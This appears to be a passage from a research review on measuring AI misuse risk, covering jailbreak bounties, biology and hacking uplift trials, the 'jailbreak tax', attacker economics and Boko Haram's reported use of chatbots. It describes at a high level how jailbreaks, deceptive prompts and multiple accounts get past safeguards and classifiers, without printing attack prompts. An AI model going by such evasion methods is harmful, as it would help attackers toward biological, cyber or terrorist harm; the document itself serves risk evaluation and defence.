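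Players solved more levels on average with the general chatbot than in the other two tasks, even though those percentages make it look like the hardest target. This is probably because more weak players got through its earlier levels and reached the last one. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of the game, but not after the levels have removed different players from each group. Staged challenges such as Anthropic's have the same problem if a reader looks only at people who passed the first question.

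Pfister and colleagues also used the records to estimate that ending a session at the third alarm would have blocked 75% of the attacks that got past all the separate defenses. The estimate assumes that players would have behaved the same way under this rule. Some would have become more cautious or opened a new session, so 75% is probably too high for determined attackers. The result still supports counting alarms as well as queries, because many successful players had set off several alarms before they succeeded.

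### Why new searchers find new flaws

Bug bounties have a longer history in ordinary software than in AI. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied public bounty programs and found that each searcher's chance of discovering another flaw in the same program soon declines. New searchers find flaws that earlier ones missed because they bring different skills and habits. A thousand more hours from the same group would therefore uncover fewer new flaws than a thousand hours from newcomers of similar ability.

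New circumstances can lead to new reports, just as new people can. Ozment notes that developers often receive a burst of reports just after a product's release, because customers use it in ways the testers had not anticipated. In a later dissertation, Ozment criticises models of vulnerability discovery for assuming, often without checking, that discoveries are independent of one another.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004), Rescorla tested whether the supply of flaws runs down as developers fix them, and could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. This is compatible with Maillart and colleagues' finding, since each searcher may run out of ideas while newcomers keep the overall rate steady. A quiet period in a bounty may then mean only that regular participants have tried everything they know.

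The same could happen with jailbreaks. OpenAI's continuing program lets earlier applicants stay on without reapplying, so they don't have to learn the system again. If few newcomers join, successes may dwindle even if the safeguards don't improve. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which several hundred people together beat every challenge, which also suggests that a varied group can find more attacks than any one member.

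### Exploit prices

Criminals and governments also buy exploits, which are working attacks on software. Exploit prices might rise if hardening a product makes its flaws more expensive to find, but the price of a single exploit is a poor guide to whether this has happened. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) discusses a Windows flaw for which Russian hackers were selling an exploit at $4,000 to anyone who could pay.

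By Schechter's argument, breaking an unpatched copy of Windows then cost at most $4,000. But the sellers could sell the exploit many times. Ten sales would have earned them $40,000, so they could have spent far more than $4,000 finding the flaw and still made a profit. An exclusive sale would have had a different price, even though the flaw and the work to find it were the same.

A rising price is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the product is harder to attack or that more buyers want to attack it. The number of sales could help to separate these explanations, since hardening should reduce supply and therefore sales, while growing demand would increase sales. But many sales are secret, so outsiders are usually more likely to learn an asking price than the number sold.

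Another problem with rewards for jailbreaks is that the developer sets them. Anthropic's maximum rose from $15,000 for the first classifiers to $35,000 for later ones, and OpenAI's rose from $25,000 to $50,000. The companies may have raised them because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because they had larger budgets or were more worried about misuse.

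## Uplift studies

Uplift trials test whether a model's help leads to success in the real world. Bounties and timed tests leave this unchecked, because they end when a model gives a sufficiently detailed answer, and nobody tries to follow it. Uplift trials usually give participants a model with some or all of its safeguards switched off, so they measure how much the help improves participants' results, not how hard that help is to obtain.

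### How a trial works

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model. Both groups have ordinary resources, usually the internet, and attempt the same task, which stands in for a harmful one. Because the assignment is random, a difference in success too large to be luck is probably due to the model. Studies of office work use the same design, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that "uplift" can refer to beneficial gains as well as dangerous ones.

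If a share $p_1$ of people succeed with the model and $p_0$ succeed without it, researchers may report the difference, the risk ratio or the odds ratio:

$$p_1-p_0, \qquad \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

An increase from 50% to 80% is a difference of 30 percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.6 and an odds ratio of 4. Two trials with the same results can therefore have very different headline figures.

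### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial to date in a real laboratory. The participants, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The 77 people in the AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

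The tasks modelled the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Staff told participants the goals but not how to reach them, and the people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from AI access cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

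The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The secondary results mostly favored the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). But these P-values are one-sided, which means they test only for a benefit. A two-sided test would double the second P-value to about 0.05, and that comparison was one of several.

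The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that starts more tasks will tend to stay ahead at every later step. A pooled analysis, which the team devised after seeing the low completion rates, estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest a modest benefit, but they are also consistent with no benefit.

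### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Many people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checked this interpretation against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

For the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory,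 so the others might not have matched their success rate even with better advice.

The models often gave wrong advice, especially when the questions were vague. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more broadly that inexperience is a weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The internet group's results give this some support, since more than half of the group succeeded in growing cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks.

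### Biology tasks on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Researchers from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and coding tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for some tasks. The paper reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

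That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4. The study was not fully randomized. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. The other 47 typically did one coding task each.

On three of the four test sets with an expert score, novices with AI did better than experts without it. On a virology test, for example, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison partly reflects how much time each group had.

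The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. Many participants would have done better by copying the model's answer.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where participants scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Everyone received the scientific paper describing the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the benefit, since nobody had to search for the paper. They also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

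The study is often cited for its finding on safeguards. In their written responses, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting sensitive information. The summary describes them as reporting little difficulty, which is a stronger claim, since someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no trouble. The percentages for participants' behavior are also all consistent with a group of 77 people, though the study lists 57.

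Even so, widespread refusals would presumably have led to more complaints. The result suggests that safeguards in mid-2025 rarely interfered with exam-style questions about dangerous biology. Such questions may look like ordinary coursework, so the result is poor evidence of how easily novices could get help with an openly harmful project.

### Developers' own trials

AI companies mostly test written plans, which are quicker to produce and safer than laboratory work. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists no such trial from the other six. It reports that Anthropic's groups had 8 to 10 people each and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

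The average score with Claude Opus 4 was 2.53 times the control group's, and with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 it was 1.70 times. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) give these ratios in a survey of earlier trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. With so few people per group, one or two unusually good plans could noticeably change the averages. Zhang and colleagues say the results still contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

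People using later models have scored higher. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's 2026 tests, reports a virology trial in which the control group scored an average of 0.27 and people using Claude Mythos Preview as an agent scored 0.68. Plans written with Mythos Preview had fewer critical failures than those written with Claude Opus 4.6 (an average of 4.3, compared with 6.6), but the typical plan would still have failed in several places.

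Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a far larger trial of a model before its release. Their 527 participants had generally taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. They wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some participants first wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI, so the team could measure how much AI helped with improving a plan separately from how much it helped with writing one.

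The team counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon added safeguards in response, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The same trial shows that expert-level answers aren't enough to establish uplift. Graders rated 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans as containing expert-level instruction, but found no material uplift over what people achieved with a search engine. A jailbreak test that only graded the answers would have had no control group, so it would have missed the lack of uplift.

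The choice of control group can also change the result. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection compared novices using its model with novices using the existing model Kimi K3. The trial was small, and its result was not statistically significant. This kind of comparison is a sensible way to estimate the risk added by one more release. But if every developer compares its model with the latest competitor, each can find little added risk while the total help available from AI models keeps growing.

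### A randomized trial of hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial on cyberattacks, which RAND ran for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people hacking exercises and let half of them use leading AI models. On three complete attacks, AI mostly made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it.

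The estimates were larger for less skilled people. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. AI helped novices most with the first few questions, perhaps because it taught them enough to continue.

Unlike Hong and colleagues' participants, these people often ran into safeguards. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages. The refusals slowed them down, but the published summary doesn't show how many people would have finished if nothing had been refused.

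The trial's results were soon out of date. In June 2026, less than a month after the trial was published, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of the same challenges with Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operators used no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when the program got stuck.

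The original participants had eight hours and used AI as a chatbot. Their results show how well people in 2025 could carry out a model's advice, which matters much less when the model can do the work itself. But no defenders were trying to detect the attack, so solving the challenges is easier than breaking into a well-run company.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Task | Time allowed | Result with AI and without |
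|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | 156 hours | 5.2% and 6.6% completed it |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Questions and coding | Up to 13 hours per task | About 17% and 5% accuracy |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Written plan | Up to two days | Average score 2.53 times as high |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written plan | One or two planning stages | Material uplift in one of four domains |
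| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Hacking exercises | Eight hours | Mostly no significant difference |

The two biology studies with the most different results, by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, used largely the same generation of models, so newer models can't explain the gap. Chance probably can't either, because a risk ratio of 3.4 is well above the upper limit of 2.62 in the laboratory trial.

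The obvious explanation is that laboratory work is harder than answering questions, but this is not enough on its own. Suppose that success requires a good plan and then good execution:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{good plan}) \times P(\text{execution}\mid\text{good plan}).$$

If AI tripled the chance of having a good plan and didn't change the chance of carrying it out, it would triple the chance of success, however hard the plan was to carry out. So in the laboratory, either AI didn't improve the plans that much, or the people who had good plans only because of AI were worse at carrying them out.

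Some evidence suggests that the plans were the problem. The models gave bad advice on the DNA task. The internet group also had 156 hours to search, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A novice who can't answer a question in an afternoon may answer it easily after a month of watching videos, so short written tests could exaggerate how much AI helps a patient attacker.

AISI found a larger benefit. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus. AISI also says novices with AI can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. The first finding is about writing procedures, so it doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues. The second seems to contradict them, but the two trials may have used different tasks, models and levels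 of support.

People's skill with the models also matters. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never gave the models a photograph of their work. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Success may depend on the quality of the questions rather than the number, and newer models handle poor questions better.

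### Whether jailbroken answers are as useful

Most biology trials removed some or all of the safeguards, but an attacker using a commercial model would first need a jailbreak. If the jailbreak makes the model less capable, the trials overstate the help the attacker gets.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss without grading any dangerous answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, used known jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were right. If the unrestricted model answers a share $a_0$ of questions correctly, and the jailbroken model is right in a share $a_J$ of the cases where it answers, the jailbreak tax is

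$$\frac{a_0-a_J}{a_0}.$$

The tax was as high as 92%. One open model solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems when unrestricted, and a tax of about 91% would leave it solving about 8%. The largest losses came from attacks that use another model to rewrite the request. Other jailbreaks and fine-tuning caused almost no loss. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax, and larger models in the same family did not have smaller losses.

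In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found, by contrast, that stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, compared with 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. Weaker models often failed to understand disguised questions that stronger models could decode and still answer.

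The two studies used different attacks as well as different models, so capability may not explain the whole difference. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their average tax is of limited practical interest. The most relevant result is for the automated technique that AISI introduced in February 2026, which got past the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful test questions, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on harmless questions by just 2%.

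Small losses in performance from a jailbreak on single questions may still add up over a long task. If a project had 20 steps and each was 2% less likely to go right, the project would be about a third less likely to succeed. In a preliminary test with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% from a selection of jailbreaks. Losses also tended to be larger on questions that needed more reasoning. This fits the heavy losses that Cunningham and colleagues measured on difficult science questions with the older Claude Opus 4.

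Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right for attackers who can find or borrow the best jailbreaks. Attackers who can't may have to use worse ones, and would get less help from the model than participants in a trial without safeguards.

### What the trials leave out

The participants in these trials had no harmful motive, and researchers often paid them for their time. Hong and colleagues' participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. One way AI might increase risk is by keeping people from giving up, but payment hid any such effect. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices get started, which suggests that this effect could matter.

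The laboratory trial also left out some of the difficulties of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials, avoid attention or combine the separate tasks into a single project. However, they were less likely to succeed because they could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and the trial ended after eight weeks. A team with different skills and a year to work might complete far more of the tasks, but nobody knows whether AI would help such a team more or less than it helps a lone novice.

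*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training could benefit more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can recognise a bad answer. A trial restricted to novices can't test this, and a trial of trained biologists would need harder tasks to leave room for improvement.

Trials in real laboratories are also slow. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, says that Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By November, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that newer models avoided some of the errors that had held participants back. A repeat with current models could find much greater uplift, though the danger might not grow in proportion. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research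 Institute expected that if a future trial showed fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

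## What real attackers do

Real attackers choose their own targets and tools and can decide that an attack isn't worth the effort, whereas participants in uplift trials work on tasks the researchers assign. The longest records of these choices concern ordinary software, where attackers ignore most of the flaws they could use.

### Which software flaws attackers exploit

Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, to decide which flaws to fix first. The score combines the damage a flaw could cause with an estimate of how easily somebody could exploit it. In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) tested how well the score predicts attacks by comparing 49,599 published flaws with a list of 1,277 that the security company Symantec had seen attackers exploit. The shares by score in this table are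 calculated from their totals.

| Group of flaws | Share that attackers exploited |
|---|---|
| Score of 9 or more | 8.7% |
| Score from 6 to just under 9 | 1.9% |
| Score below 6 | 1.3% |
| Included in attack kits for sale on the black market | 75.7% |
| Public demonstration code, but not in a kit | 4.1% |
| Neither in a kit nor with public demonstration code | 2.1% |

Flaws with high scores were about seven times as likely to be exploited as those with low scores, but more than 90% of the high-scoring flaws never appeared on Symantec's list. About one in five of the flaws that attackers exploited had a low score.

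Demonstration code was also a weak sign that attackers would exploit a flaw. Security researchers write it to prove that a flaw is real, often to claim a reward, and attackers rarely developed it further. Similarly, a jailbreak found in a robustness test shows that an attack is possible, but not that anyone outside the test will use it.

Inclusion in an attack kit was a far better predictor. Some of this predictive power may be circular, since sellers have good reason to choose exploits that already work, and Symantec may look hardest for attacks from known kits.

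Allodi and Massacci compared exploited flaws with otherwise similar ones, using the case-control method that medical researchers had used to link smoking with lung cancer. They developed this approach further in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014). In the earlier paper, fixing flaws by score alone reduced the expected risk by about 3%. Also considering whether an exploit was public or for sale raised the reduction to as much as 60%.

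Symantec's list records whether attackers used a flaw, not how often, and it leaves out direct attacks by skilled individuals on particular companies. The counts also predate language models that can write exploits, so they don't show what attackers do when a new exploit takes almost no effort to write.

### Work-averse attackers

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) tries to explain why attackers use so few flaws. Building an exploit takes a lot of work, but running it takes little. An attacker with a working exploit therefore has little reason to build another until the first is no longer profitable.

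In their model, existing exploits can reach a share $\theta$ of $N$ target machines, and adding a new one would increase the share to $\theta'$. Owners patch their machines at a rate $\lambda$, each compromised machine earns $r$ a year, and the attacker discounts future income at a rate $\delta$. If the new exploit costs $C$ to build, their profit equation implies that adding it at time $T$ changes the attacker's total profit by

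$$e^{-\delta T}\left[\frac{rN(\theta'-\theta)}{\lambda+\delta}-C\right].$$

The fraction is the income from machines that only the new exploit can reach. Suppose a compromised machine earns \$2 a year and $\lambda+\delta=2$, so each newly reachable machine is worth \$1 in total. A \$5,000 exploit then pays for itself only if it reaches more than 5,000 new machines. A second flaw in the same version of a program reaches no new machines, so building an exploit for it would waste the \$5,000.

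Under this expression, an attacker would build a profitable exploit immediately and would never build an unprofitable one. The paper gets a finite waiting time by adding a condition on marginal profit, so its predictions about which flaws attackers choose are more convincing than its formula for when they switch.

Allodi and colleagues tested the predictions on up to three years of attack records from more than a million computers. In all four types of software they studied, when a computer was attacked twice, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same exploit.

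The clearest exception supports the theory. Attackers used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, but the published exploit code for the second was essentially a rearranged copy of the code for the first. The second exploit took almost no work to build, so leaving it out would have saved almost no effort. The results for server software were mixed.

The model's constant patching rate does not easily explain reuse after 1,000 days. If owners patched 90% of machines in six months and continued at that rate, only about three machines in a million would still be vulnerable after 1,000 days. Presumably some owners almost never update, much as some requests in a jailbreak test are far harder than the rest. An old attack program may also keep running because nobody has turned it off.

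The records may also exaggerate reuse, because a security product recognises familiar attacks more easily than new ones. Allodi and colleagues mention other possible explanations, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits. Their regressions explained at most 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

Jailbreakers have the same reason to reuse old attacks, but they can't always do so. A company that runs its own model can block a known jailbreak for every user at once, without waiting for millions of owners to install a patch. Developers can't patch open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so an old jailbreak should keep working on those copies indefinitely.

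If the cost of building an exploit falls to zero, the work-averse attacker becomes the all-powerful attacker of traditional security models, who uses every available flaw. Sperisen and colleagues' low-cost hacking test with Claude Code suggests that some costs are already falling quickly, so attackers' past restraint may be a poor guide to their future behavior.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

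*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) asks why most internet users come to no obvious harm in a given year, even though most neglect basic precautions. Florêncio and Herley argue that criminals who attack large numbers of people have to make a profit on average, so they will not find and use every opening a person leaves, contrary to the weakest-link view of security.

One example is a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Anyone who knows the name can get into the account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so a strategy that works against one customer would lose money if a criminal tried it on everybody.

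Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition as

$$E\{G\}-C>0,$$

where $E\{G\}$ is the average gain per attack, counting failures, and $C$ is the average cost. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money, which is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most transfers from a stolen account, for instance, so thieves need accomplices to move the money on, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice.

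Some attackers don't have to choose victims because they target everyone. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to its cost, as with spam. Most types of attack need some work for each target, so the attacker has to guess in advance who will be profitable.

Attackers struggle to guess who is worth attacking when few people are. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and one attack in 20 must pay off, the attacker needs a clue that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Herley notes that a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common in women with breast cancer as in women without it. With a clue that good, only about one attack in 700 would pay off.

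Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, adds that criminals who work on each target individually can reach far fewer people than those who attack at scale. To compete, they need victims worth much more than average and a way to recognise them.

For AI systems, the argument fits prompt injection best. A malicious email is scalable in Herley's sense, but attackers still have to make money from what the hijacked agents do. A high success rate in a test doesn't show that they can make money this way.

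Language models could also make more attacks scalable. If a model could find out the name of someone's dog for 2 cents, a million names would cost \$20,000, and the bank password attack might become profitable. Florêncio and Herley's conclusion depends on how much that research costs, so it could become outdated even if people's passwords stay the same.

The argument fits jailbreaking less well. Herley points out that with two billion internet users and perhaps two million attackers, there would be 1,000 users for every attacker, so few people can face a persistent one. With jailbreaks, attackers outnumber targets, since many would-be attackers can all try the same few leading models. If one of them finds a jailbreak and shares it, the others may not need to find their own.

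### Attacks on machine learning systems

Much academic work on fooling machine learning models relies on gradients computed from a model's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues, working with people from industry, looked for evidence that criminals do the same. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients.

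*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes obstacles to attacking programs that watch a company's network for intruders. An outsider normally can't see the program's weights or send it test queries. Changing one feature of the network traffic also tends to change others, which limits what the attacker can do. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the view that simple changes, made without any knowledge of the model, are the most practical way to evade such programs.

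Failing to find such an attacker is weaker evidence than it may seem. A victim usually sees that a malicious input got through but not how the attacker produced it, and a careful attacker has no reason to reveal the method.

The practical obstacles are also smaller for language models. Anyone can query a commercial chatbot, or download an open-weight model and compute its gradients. But real attackers may still choose simpler methods. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, ready-made templates succeeded on half the requests with far less computation than gradient attacks, and someone who only wants an answer has little reason to use a slower method. A developer could therefore learn more about ordinary misuse by testing known templates than by running an elaborate search, though the search is a better test of what a determined attacker could do.

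### Boko Haram's use of AI

The most detailed account of an armed group using chatbots comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. Her study appeared on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. The interviewees came from both of the group's main factions.

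The former members said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described using AI to plan attacks, design explosive devices, fix weapons, organise supplies and avoid detection. Earlier accounts of jihadist groups had mostly described them using AI to make propaganda.

The attackers used familiar methods to evade safeguards. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards", but the quote doesn't indicate how often they failed.

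In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich describes the group's dedicated AI units and organised training in using chatbots. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that liaisons from the Islamic State taught commanders how to get past safety filters. A fighter with no skill at jailbreaking could therefore rely on someone who had already learned how, instead of working it out alone. Timed tests and uplift trials that study people one at a time would miss this help.

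Other extremists pool their effort more informally. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes an analysis by Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats. They saw extremist supporters in messaging channels sharing prompts, coordinating ways to get the answers they wanted and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Sharing a subscription suggests that some of them have very little money, but they benefit from other people's work.

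Juelich's interviews are good evidence that Boko Haram tried hard to use commercial models and sometimes got past their safeguards. They are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the results were, because the group was building bombs long before it used chatbots and there is no comparison group of fighters without AI. Former members may also misremember events or exaggerate the importance of a new tool.

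The Decoder reports that a faction used AI to work out how fighters could jump over defensive trenches on motorcycles, as in a film. During training, 18 fighters died and eight made the jump, though a judge reading the model's answer might well have rated it detailed and helpful.

The published accounts don't give the number of attempts, the hours spent or the share of requests that failed, so nobody can place Boko Haram on an effort curve. A future study could ask former members how long they usually kept trying after a refusal and what they did when they gave up.

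### Who gets caught

AI developers have their own records of misuse, including every prompt from the accounts they catch. These records can show exactly how many times someone tried, which interviews can't. But developers see only the attackers they detect, and those are probably the less careful ones.

Suppose 900 careless people and 100 careful ones misuse a model, and the developer catches 450 of the careless people and 5 of the careful ones. Careful attackers are 10% of the total but only about 1% of those caught. A report based on the 455 people caught would make the typical attacker look less skilled than they are, and would miss almost all of the group that most needs attention.

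The same problem affects conclusions about which methods attackers use. A developer that monitors for known jailbreaks will mostly find misuse that involves them, even if other people are using new ones. Counting accounts introduces another error, because one persistent person with ten accounts looks like ten people who each gave up quickly.

Interviews have different gaps from the evidence developers collect. Juelich could speak only to people who had left Boko Haram, survived and agreed to talk, but they could include people no developer had noticed. The two kinds of evidence are therefore more useful together than either is alone. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, Hersman, who has proposed a center where officials and AI companies could share threat information, says such interviews become much more valuable when combined with other intelligence.

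A shared center could roughly estimate how many attackers developers miss. If investigators found 40 accounts on seized phones and the developer had already flagged 10 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 25%. The estimate would apply only to people similar to those whose phones were seized, but it would be better than assuming the accounts developers catch are typical.

### Substitution

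If one model refuses, an attacker can try a commercial model with weaker safeguards, an open-weight model, a search engine or a textbook. Someone who needs only one route will usually take the easiest that works. FAR.AI found a large gap between commercial models in the effort needed to break them, but that gap matters little to an attacker who can get an equally useful answer from the easier model.

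The alternatives are not always equally useful, however. Let $u_j$ be the chance that an attacker succeeds using route $j$, and $c_j$ the effort needed to get help that way. With a budget of $B$, the best available chance is

$$U(B)=\max\{u_j : c_j\le B\}.$$

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success without AI, 12% with an open-weight model that takes one hour to break, and 20% with a leading model that takes seven hours. Someone with five hours would use the open-weight model, so strengthening the leading model's safeguards until they take 70 hours to break would make no difference to them. Someone with ten hours would switch to the open-weight model, and their chance of success would fall from 20% to 12%. This reduction of 8 percentage points is smaller than the 10-point gap between using the leading model and using no AI.

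A safeguard is most valuable when the model behind it can do something that no easily available model can. As open-weight models improve, the same safeguard prevents less harm, even if it becomes no easier to break. But if every leading developer has strong safeguards and open-weight models are far behind, an attacker may have no good substitute.

Boko Haram has used models from at least six companies, which shows that switching between models is practical. Refusals may not have caused the switching, since the group may have used whatever was free, worked on a phone or had a familiar name. DW also cites a study suggesting that about a third of chatbots might help extremists who ask in the right way. If that is roughly correct, an attacker trying chatbots at random would need about three tries on average to find a helpful one.

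However, a work-averse attacker may give up after trying one or two well-known models, or waste days on a bad answer without realising that another model would have given a better one. A single developer's safeguards can therefore still prevent some harm, though less than if attackers couldn't switch models.

A prompt injection attacker can't choose which model a victim uses but can often choose a different victim. A company that switches to a more robust agent may therefore protect itself but send some attackers to other victims. An attacker who wants that particular company's files can't switch to another victim.

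### Attackers who don't give up

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary attackers, but a few unusual ones may cause most of the harm. If 1,000 criminals each do \$1,000 of damage and one does \$100 million, that one attacker causes 99% of the total. Studying the average attacker's habits would then be of almost no help in estimating the expected loss.

The research on software attacks doesn't cover every kind of attacker. Herley's argument is about criminals who want money, and it fails if an attacker places no practical limit on the value of success. Someone who wants to kill large numbers of people for a cause doesn't need the attack to make money. Allodi and colleagues exclude specialist groups that study a few valuable targets, find previously unknown flaws and design the whole attack around one victim. Those groups launch only a small fraction of attacks.

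Even determined attackers have reasons to save effort. States reuse exploits they already have, as RAND noted, and Boko Haram used ordinary commercial chatbots. But unlike less determined attackers, they will do more work if easy methods fail.

Observed effort is a poor measure of how hard attackers are willing to try. Someone who gets an answer in ten minutes leaves a record of a ten-minute attack, even if they would have continued for a month. If better safeguards stop the simple attacks, some of the people using them will give up and others will switch to harder ones, but we can't tell from past records how many would do each.

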